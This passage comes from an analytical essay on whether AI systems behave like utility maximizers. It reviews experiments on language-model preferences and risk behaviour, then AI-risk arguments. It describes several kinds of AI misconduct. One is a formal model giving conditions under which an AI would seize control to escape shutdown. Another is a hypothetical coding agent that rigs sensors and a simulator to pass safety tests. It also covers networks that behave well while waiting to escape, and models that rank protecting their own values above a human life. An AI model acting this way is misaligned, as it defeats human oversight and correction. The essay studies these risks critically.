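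Misapplying the model could destroy fish populations. Managers calculated a single maximum sustainable yield (MSY) for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, by combining separate populations that live around different underwater mountains. Fish on one mountain don't replace fish caught on another, so boats could wipe out one population while the total still looked healthy. Pauly and Froese report that many spawning groups collapsed.

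Pauly and Froese also criticize later scientists for adding a parameter that moves the peak of the growth curve. At one setting, the maximum catch comes from a stock at 12 percent of its unfished size, which makes a badly depleted stock look fine. Behavioral economists had a similar problem with parameters they could adjust to fit almost anything. However, Pauly and Froese's preferred curve isn't guaranteed to be right either, since a real stock doesn't have to grow fastest at exactly half its unfished size.

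### From a target to a limit

Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) remained in use after its "epitaph" was published. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes it, and most regional fisheries bodies have adopted it. A 1976 US law required managers to aim instead for an "optimum" yield that takes social and economic effects into account, a standard that the historian McEvoy called slippery and ill-defined. Because the alternative is so vague, lawmakers can find a specific number like MSY attractive even when nobody can measure it precisely.

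Most fisheries scientists now treat MSY as a limit to stay below, and a 1995 UN agreement and the European Union's 2013 rules set it as one. Managers who aimed for the stock size that produces MSY and hit it on average would still have too few fish about half the time. Keeping a somewhat larger stock reduces the catch only slightly, because the growth curve is nearly flat at the top. In the example above, a stock of about 61,000 tonnes still supplies 9,500 tonnes a year, 95 percent of the maximum, with 22 percent less fishing effort. Australia's rules set the most profitable catch as the target, which usually leaves more fish in the water than MSY does because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful.

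Setting the catch as a share of the stock instead of a fixed tonnage also makes mistakes less dangerous, because the catch falls as the stock does. Managers who believe that $r$ is 0.5 will take 25 percent of the stock each year. If $r$ is really 0.4, the stock settles at 37,500 tonnes and yields 9,375 tonnes a year, only 6 percent below the true maximum. Managers still need a reasonable estimate of how many fish there are.

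Pauly and Froese conclude that maximum sustainable yield (MSY) did harm because people abused it, and that the original model, used as a limit, would serve fisheries better than many of its more complicated replacements. It is hard to say how much overfishing the model caused, since governments and fishing companies had their own reasons to want large catches.

### Why the foraging models did less damage

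Foraging models made many wrong predictions, but Krebs and his coauthors could detect an error by watching five birds, and the error did no practical harm. In a fishery, it can take ten or twenty years to discover that the quota is too high, and by then the fish may be gone.

Foraging researchers also listed their constraints, so others knew what to change. Houston and colleagues could add recognition time while keeping the rest of the model. Pauly and Froese say that fisheries models often don't state their basic assumption that $r$ and $K$ stay constant. A manager who receives only a recommended tonnage can't tell that it depends on this assumption.

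The biggest difference was that the exact optimum mattered more in fisheries than in biology. Biologists could learn from great tits that the supply of good prey matters more than the supply of poor prey, even if the birds didn't become choosy at exactly the predicted moment. But a fixed quota set at the estimated maximum is safe only if the estimate isn't too high.

Arguments about idealized AI agents also differ in how much they depend on the idealization. Omohundro's chess player has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it plays imperfectly and its preferences are a little inconsistent. The off-switch game's guarantee, however, depends on a human who makes no mistakes. Anyone who relied on it would need to leave a margin for human error, as fisheries managers now leave a margin below the maximum catch.

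## What tests of language models show about the assumption

Omohundro and Bostrom had no advanced AI systems to test, but researchers can now run experiments on language models. When a model does something its developers didn't want, it might be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it might just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each kind of failure contributes. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

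$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct, so its incoherence is 1. If a model alternates between 11 and 15, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

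Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this pattern. But it also appeared among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones and much less consistent.

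As Qwen3 models grew larger, they made fewer errors overall. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

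Averaging several answers to the same question made o4-mini more consistent, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging is less useful when an agent takes actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What the critics said about "incoherence"

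The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that a system with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent. With a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, a system has hardly any error, but nearly all of it is variance. The amount of error matters on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a random slip on any of them means failure, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of its tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90 percent. The second agent is far more able to carry out a plan, including a harmful one, although both agents' failures are equally random.

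The definition also has little to do with pursuing goals. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't do the task, not because they were aiming for a different point. The critic also thought that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasized the exceptions.

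Hägele and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that systems which optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of this general kind. The post responds by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's observation that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers work hard to get systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods, rather than picking systems at random. One of the researchers later agreed that nearly every useful property is rare in this sense, and said the point was that each one takes work to produce.

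A commenter said that calling this measure "incoherence" repeated the naming mistake McDermott criticized in 1976. One of the researchers largely agreed, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent" and warn that their method can't confidently measure open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They kept the finding about long reasoning, which the commenter agreed they could have reported honestly.

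The researchers still defended the measure. They argued that developers train models to make fewer errors of any kind, so nothing in training specifically removes the random ones, and that a model that deceived people consistently would show up as biased. The second point is right if the test includes the situations in which the model would deceive. But the experiments are mostly evidence about how reliable models are, not about whether they have goals. A chess program with a fixed goal and very little time might blunder differently in every game, and a spell-checker that always makes the same wrong correction has no goal.

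### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested something closer to the textbook definition of a utility maximizer. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers, using the formula

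$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ measures how much that utility fluctuates, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84 percent of the time. Like the Boltzmann model of human choice, this describes a maximizer with random noise.

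The utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

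Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of the values are alarming. GPT-4o, for instance, treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show the models would actively resist such a change.

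A lack of cycles in a model's preferences is a fairly weak sign of values. A program that always chose the longer description would have no cycles either, because any rule that gives each option a score produces a consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence, since they predicted a model's utilities from its internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. That suggests the models compute some kind of evaluation, but a network can contain information that it doesn't use to make decisions.

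Another of their results fits the standard model poorly. GPT-4o discounted delayed payments along a hyperbola, and hyperbolas fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of money $n$ months away by $1+0.2n$. It prefers 1,000 dollars today to 1,100 in a month, which it values at 917, but it also prefers 1,100 dollars in 13 months to 1,000 in 12, because it values them at 306 and 294. If it keeps discounting from the present, it will change its mind as the date approaches, and it could pay once to switch to the later payment and again to switch back. An agent that discounts at a constant rate, as in Sutton and Barto's formula, never reverses its preference like this. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that a hyperbola gives considerable weight to the distant future.

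### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues found that completeness, among other properties, increased with scale, but their prompt didn't let the models decline to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, using a response scale with or without a neutral option. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when it had no neutral option, as in the earlier study, but answered "No preference" for every pair when it had one.

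The experiment shows that the apparent ranking of countries depended on forcing the model to pick one. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers may have trained it to choose the neutral option, and that choice could mean either indifference or a gap in its preferences. Offering eleven lives in one country against ten in another would help separate these explanations.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

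Larger changes of setting matter more. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made these choices either with no particular task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but about 61 percent of them changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

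In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator wastes money unless he acts on a single price per life. In these experiments, the rate at which models traded money for lives typically varied by a factor of about 1.9 between settings. In the school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it never did so when it had no particular task.

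Trhlik and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models chose whatever suited the essay or the post, in which case the results reveal less about any values the models have. This is a problem for both sides, because a model answering a bare question with "A" or "B" may also be giving the answer it predicts people want.

Models' moral choices are also only partly consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of choices each, varying the seriousness of the cases and the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. No model's choices did so in all 12 sets, and GPT-5.2 came closest with 10.

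### Using the theorems as tests

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach based on representation theorems. A researcher can check whether a model's choices satisfy a theorem's axioms without knowing what objective those choices fit. Andrews uses versions of the theorems that work with a limited number of choices, because nobody can ask a model about every possible gamble.

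One of these tests might give a model 10 dollars to spend on apples and loaves of bread. Suppose that when an apple costs 1 dollar and a loaf 2, the model buys 2 apples and 4 loaves, and when the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for 8 dollars, so judging by its choices, it prefers each bundle to the other. The standard consistency score is calculated by shrinking the budgets until this contradiction disappears. Here that happens at 80 percent of the original budgets, so the model scores 0.8, while a consistent shopper scores 1.

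A similar test covers beliefs. It calculates the largest profit, per dollar staked, that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities.

According to Andrews, earlier studies found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in the shopping test, better than people in similar experiments, though it only had to choose between two goods. Telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. Another group built money pumps and sets of bets that exploited language models' inconsistencies. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that reasoned more. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer. This doesn't contradict Tak and colleagues' result, because the two groups measured different things.

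High scores can also reflect the instructions a model receives. In its tests of continuity and independence, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) told models to act as money-maximizing agents. Passing these tests shows that a model can act like a utility maximizer when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. The paper did, however, find that reasoning models tended to maximize expected money in later economic tasks that gave them no explicit objective.

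Andrews also suggests penalizing inconsistency during training. Developers would then be deliberately adding the pressure toward coherence that, according to the coherence argument, would arise without anyone intending it. Like the traders who used the option formula, they would be helping to make their model of the agent true. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behavior, since a perfectly consistent system could have terrible beliefs and goals. He also thinks it natural to test a model within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that a model playing a forecaster should agree with one playing a shopper.

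### Do the preferences affect what models do?

If a model has a utility function and acts on it, it should work harder for outcomes it values more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, and the fitted utilities predicted its other choices correctly about 94 percent of the time. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, judged which of two entries was better.

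| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Over 8,400 comparisons, the models' preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Asking them to try harder did improve it, so they weren't already doing their best. They might not have believed in the sponsor, or they might try equally hard whatever the prize, as a conscientious translator would. Either way, a consistent ranking in a questionnaire is poor evidence that a model will make an effort to bring about what it ranks highest.

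*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related gap in strategic games. The models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in their answers to standard preference questions than in how they played the games.

Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted for longer or shorter at a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive it. The harmful outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's study did make the models' writing worse, but this may have been a mild form of refusal, since developers had probably trained the models to avoid those outcomes.

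The worse writing is systematic, since random slips wouldn't favor one prompt over the other across many comparisons. But several kinds of system could produce it. A model might be weighing outcomes and choosing the best one, or it might have learned a habit of doing less when a request looks dubious, and a utility function can describe either.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could try to do so by varying how much harm the sponsor's project would do, or by offering the model another way to prevent the harm, and checking whether the model's effort changes as it would if the model followed a single set of tradeoffs.

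### Newer models and gambles

The broadest test of models released in 2026 is about risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. Because the offers were whole numbers, a model that always chose the option with the higher average would appear to switch from the gamble to the certain tokens at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The newer models were also less sensitive to wording.

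Newer models also often made the same choice regardless of the story around a gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 21 situations, including choices about medicine, farming and an AI's own computing power. The situation changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 of them and GPT-5.6's in only one, an investment decision for a pension fund. When the older models chose the option with the lower average, most had calculated the averages correctly but gave something else more weight.

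In one question, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or gamble on an equal chance of 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 took the guaranteed 14, saying it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. In a version with 34 guaranteed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the gamble, citing its average of 45. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones. Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models they compared on repeated and reworded questions.

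Maximizing the average number of tokens is only one way to maximize expected utility, so these results don't establish a trend toward expected-utility maximization, though Mikaelson and colleagues suggest something like it. Someone who values each extra token a little less than the last will sensibly accept fewer than 10 for certain, and an AI that prefers human oversight can be just as consistent as one that prefers autonomy. Treating any number in a question as something to maximize looks more like solving a textbook exercise than like wanting autonomy, but it could still cause harm if the model managed a pension fund that way.

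Even the most consistent models didn't follow the rule everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when a gamble was worth 10 dollars, but it would accept about 8 percent less than the average payoff to avoid a gamble worth 10 million dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused the question about autonomy 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the certain option came first. A safety filter apparently produced the refusals, so they may reflect the product more than the model's preferences.

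### Training on stories about AI

Models might also behave like the dangerous machines in their training text, as Turner suspected. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

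This supports the general idea that descriptions of AI can influence AI. It is less direct evidence about stories of ruthless maximizers, because an AI can be misaligned without maximizing anything. A more direct test would be to train one model on stories about machines that pursue a single goal at any cost and another on stories about machines that are merely dishonest or careless, then check whether only the first became more consistent in pursuing goals. If so, researchers who write about paperclip maximizers would have a small reason to worry about their examples ending up in training data.

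### From these models to stronger ones

The trends across models are mixed. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, larger models had more consistent preferences. But of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the least. Opus 5 departs from the trend toward risk neutrality, though it is one of the newest models in its study. Developers' training choices therefore seem to matter as well as scale, so it is risky to extrapolate any one of these trends to a much more capable system.

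One of the Hot Mess researchers defended this kind of extrapolation by noting that trends in models' errors have often held from tiny networks to the best models. That record is a reason to take such measurements seriously, but it mostly concerns the number of errors. The share of errors that comes from variance rose or fell as models grew, depending on how difficult the questions were. Several critics of the paper also pointed out that AI companies are trying to build systems that stay on course through long projects. If they succeed, later models will have less of the weakness that experiments on 2025 models measured.

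Most of the tests also used hypothetical questions. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to these may be especially unreliable when a model can tell it is being tested. Stronger models would presumably be better at recognizing tests, so questionnaire results could diverge further from behavior, in either direction, as models improve.

Evidence from present models can count against some versions of the assumption. One version holds that a system able to write good essays and solve hard science problems must already have fixed exchange rates between all outcomes. The fact that these rates change between a school essay and a news article is evidence against that version. Omohundro's forecast is harder to test because it is about systems that examine and rewrite themselves, and none of these experiments let a model choose its successor's preferences and then be affected by that choice.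 A safely contained experiment that did so could show whether the model removes its inconsistencies, as Omohundro expected, or keeps those it has no reason to remove, as Bales argued it might.

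## Which arguments for AI risk still need a utility maximizer

Nobody can yet run experiments on machines far more capable than people, so the case for worrying about them still rests largely on argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make that case without the utility maximizer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote that he wanted to avoid relying on "utility function maximization". He used six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

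1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that understand what power over humans would gain them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause over 1 trillion dollars of damage.
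5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

### Planning without a utility function

In Carlsmith's argument, a system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly, or does something close enough that the same predictions hold. He doesn't assume that such a system maximizes expected utility, that it plans all the time, or that its goals are simple, long-term or constant. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a planner, but a bottle cap and a randomly twitching robot don't, even though a utility function can describe both.

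The argument that an AI has reason to avoid being switched off still holds if the AI's preferences have gaps. An AI that manages a company's expansion might be unable to rank two cities, but it can still work out that the company won't expand into either if someone switches it off.

Carlsmith's argument is weakened more if the system has only short-term goals. An AI whose only goal is to book a flight for tomorrow gains almost nothing by taking over a data center, because the flight will have left before the takeover could help. If every system were like this, premise 4 would be much less likely to be true. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require long-term goals, but his conclusion depends on some systems having goals that extend far enough into the future to make power useful.

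Carlsmith lists muddy concepts of agency among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. He also gives reasons planning systems might not matter much. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, and companies may prefer specialized tools.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion by looking at training. They argue that people will sometimes reward bad behavior by mistake, and that networks that understand how people train them will learn to exploit those mistakes. They also expect networks to learn goals that carry over to new situations, some of them broad enough to apply over long periods and on a large scale. A network with a broad goal would have reason to gain power, and to behave well while people could still correct it.

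They define a goal as something the network represents internally and uses to choose actions by their expected results. A goal doesn't have to explain everything the network does. A network trained to increase sales might have no such goal and have learned only habits, such as flattering customers and hiding the refund button. It would still cheat people, but it wouldn't behave well for months while waiting for a chance to escape, because that takes a plan. Predicting long-term deception therefore requires assuming that the network has goals, though not a utility function, while predicting cheating requires neither.

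### One open-ended desire

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make a much more confident argument. Their thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

Carlsmith reviewed the book in 2025, shortly before he started a job at Anthropic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he reconstructs the core of the argument:

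1. Current techniques produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could get what it most wants by taking over the world and then optimizing hard.
4. A superintelligence built with current techniques will therefore do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so it could always do slightly better by using a little more matter and energy. This argument doesn't require the AI's strange drives to form a neat utility function.

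Carlsmith answers that an AI can find takeover somewhat attractive and still decide against it. Its decision also depends on how satisfied it is with its other options, how much it dislikes the actions that takeover would require, and how much it fears failing. If an AI values the resources it would gain at 3 and its aversion to deceiving people counts for 10, it will turn down any plan that requires deception. A single open-ended desire is enough to make the AI choose takeover only if nothing else weighs against it, which is roughly the case when takeover is easy and has no downside for the AI. Here the argument relies on one part of the ideal model, the assumption that the agent cares about outcomes above everything else.

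If a superintelligence has a thousand ways to take over and 990 of them involve deception, an aversion to deception still leaves it ten. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbor*. Carlsmith takes it seriously and points out that it would apply even to an AI with perfectly human morals. He also doubts that absolute prohibitions would help, since an AI that refused to run even the slightest risk of breaking a rule might be useless.

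He accepts another large part of the book's case, that if an AI's long-term goals are slightly wrong and it pursues them hard enough, the result will be worth roughly nothing to humans. But he thinks a rule against seizing power can tolerate more error, because an AI uses it to reject options and doesn't try to maximize it. In his analogy, an AI with a slightly odd concept of a cat can usually still recognize one in an unusual photograph, but an AI that searched for the most cat-like image possible would look for exactly the cases where its concept goes wrong.

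Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's AIs only occasionally face situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligence would face them constantly. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid some of this by making an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then testing it at its new level. He disagrees that doom is nearly certain, but still calls relying on powerful AIs with strange drives "an extremely scary situation".

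### Bits of information about what people want

Two formal papers from 2026 again model the agent as an exact maximizer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that judges actions only by their outcomes. The designer can't specify exactly what people want, so gives the agent an imperfect proxy. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximizes the proxy.

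The three researchers compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the whole world. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between these two cases. Their main theorem is that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

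$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D(V^\dagger \,\|\, v).$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits the substitute contains about what people really want, and $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The value $v$ is slightly above what an agent achieves by maximizing a random objective, and $D$ measures how far apart the two values are.

If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more, suggesting that describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of descriptions. But by their formula, the number of bits needed depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes only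 about 10 bits.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. In a second version of the theorem, the agent can treat similar outcomes alike. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but they assume that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If the agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid ran safely all year", $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to about 4 bits.

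Another of their theorems covers part of the removal test, using an agent that gives up some of its score to stay close to harmless random behavior. If the best uninformed policies don't all turn out equally well, even a tiny amount of information about what people want is enough for some agent of this kind to outperform all of them. The proof of catastrophe therefore depends on unlimited optimization, but the theorem doesn't show how much optimization is too much.

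Marklund and colleagues write in the abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. In the conclusion, they acknowledge that systems which stop learning before release don't explicitly optimize such an objective. They leave to future work the question of whether those systems act as if they do.

The example of a coding agent assumes much less about the agent. An electricity company rewards the agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive and then alters the simulator. A merely competent agent could do this and cause a disastrous blackout.

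### When a machine would fight its operators

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better by seizing control than by cooperating. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per step and discounts later rewards by $\gamma$. At each step, its operators switch it off with probability $p$. It can instead pay a cost $C$ and spend one step taking over, after which it is safe forever. Takeover always succeeds. The AI does better by taking over if

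$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, the agent will give up as much as 48.75 units to take over. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10 percent risk, it will give up at most 3.74. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, it won't take over even if the risk is 50 percent and taking over requires giving up no units.

Small changes to the model make a large difference. If takeover can fail and failure means shutdown, then in the first case, when an attempt uses up 1 unit, the AI needs at least a 52 percent chance of success to have a reason to try. If instead the AI has a task that lasts ten steps and doesn't care what happens afterward, it expects 9.56 units from cooperating. Taking over means giving up the first step and earning at most 9, so it has no reason to try even if the attempt uses up nothing.

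The reward is also the same before and after takeover, so the AI gains only safety from the off switch. If the operators never used the switch, the AI would have no reason to take over. The model therefore includes self-preservation but not the desire for more resources, which is much of the reason the AI takes over in the paperclip story.

Saklakov also proves that an aligned AI never fights, but the proof represents alignment as a loss from fighting that exceeds any possible gain, so the result is true by construction. Another of Saklakov's theorems is that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, humans and the AI cannot remain in a stable peace. Humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and the AI will expect them to. The argument assumes that both sides know each other's incentives, which people would find hard to establish.

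Saklakov's paper also states an earlier result more strongly than its source did. Turner and colleagues proved that shutdown is suboptimal for "most" reward functions, in their special sense, in certain environments. Saklakov reports that they proved it for "almost any" reward function, and a footnote credits the same result to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Yet in Saklakov's table of six cases, the AI prefers to fight in only two.

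| Argument | What it takes from the ideal model | A weaker replacement | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Goals that reach far ahead | Goals that end with each task | Accidents and misuse, but little reason to seek power |
| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | Broad goals that carry over to new situations | Separate habits | Cheating, but not long-term deception |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An open-ended desire that nothing outweighs | The same desire plus a strong aversion to seizing power | Danger where the aversion fails to cover some easy route |
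| Marklund and colleagues | Exact maximization of a fixed objective | Limited optimization | Harm from loopholes, but no proof of catastrophe |
| Saklakov | An unlimited future and certain success | A short task or a risky takeover | A reason to fight only if the odds and the stakes are high enough |

### Rough goals may be dangerous enough

People who expect dangerous AI can accept nearly all of this, because the commercial pressure to build persistent AI doesn't depend on the AI having complete preferences. A company that uses an AI to develop a drug wants it to respond to a failed trial, replace a supplier who goes bankrupt and stay within budget. Developers therefore have reason to reward systems for getting results over long periods, and those who do it better will win customers.

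Humans control what happens to chimpanzees despite having inconsistent preferences and poor self-control, so an AI might likewise gain control over humans without being a utility maximizer. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but not decisive, partly because people can shape how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to shape human evolution.

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith says that he takes this commercial argument for long-term goals more seriously than the idea that AIs will acquire them by accident, but he thinks it supports less than some people suppose. Customers may want an AI that works toward a result for several years, but few will pay for one that tries to optimize every galaxy forever. An AI might also pursue a profit only because it is following instructions, and stop when they change. Some useful AIs, such as ones that watch other AIs for suspicious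 behavior, may not need long-term goals.

The strongest case for danger therefore relies on a claim about what developers will build instead of assuming a utility maximizer. This claim is easier to check, but it is less general because it leaves open how far ahead the systems will plan and what other goals they will have.

### Evolution's many values

Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing from biology that intelligence in the real world can't work by maximizing one quantity. Evolution gave animals many partly independent mechanisms for rejecting bad actions. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, and the crack of a twig can make it flee from something it was approaching. These mechanisms often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage because each can restrain the others.

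He also argues that true maximization is physically impossible. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to compare roughly $4\times10^{88}$ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. An AI that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider obstacles such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then every interaction between its remedies for them.

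The calculation rules out an exact maximizer, but Omohundro had already conceded that and predicted approximate ones. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without comparing every possible sequence of moves. Heylighen would reply that any shortcut needs a sense of what is relevant, and that living things get this sense from their values. But a chess program's criteria for relevance, such as the safety of its king, serve the goal of winning and include nothing about kindness.

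Heylighen's argument is stronger when he applies it to language models, which learn what is relevant from human writing and so pick up human values along with facts. A model that plans a paperclip factory chooses each step partly because it is plausible, not only because it would lead to more paperclips. Heylighen puts the probability that the model would suggest using human flesh at zero. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's point that an AI can have motives that restrain its ambitions.

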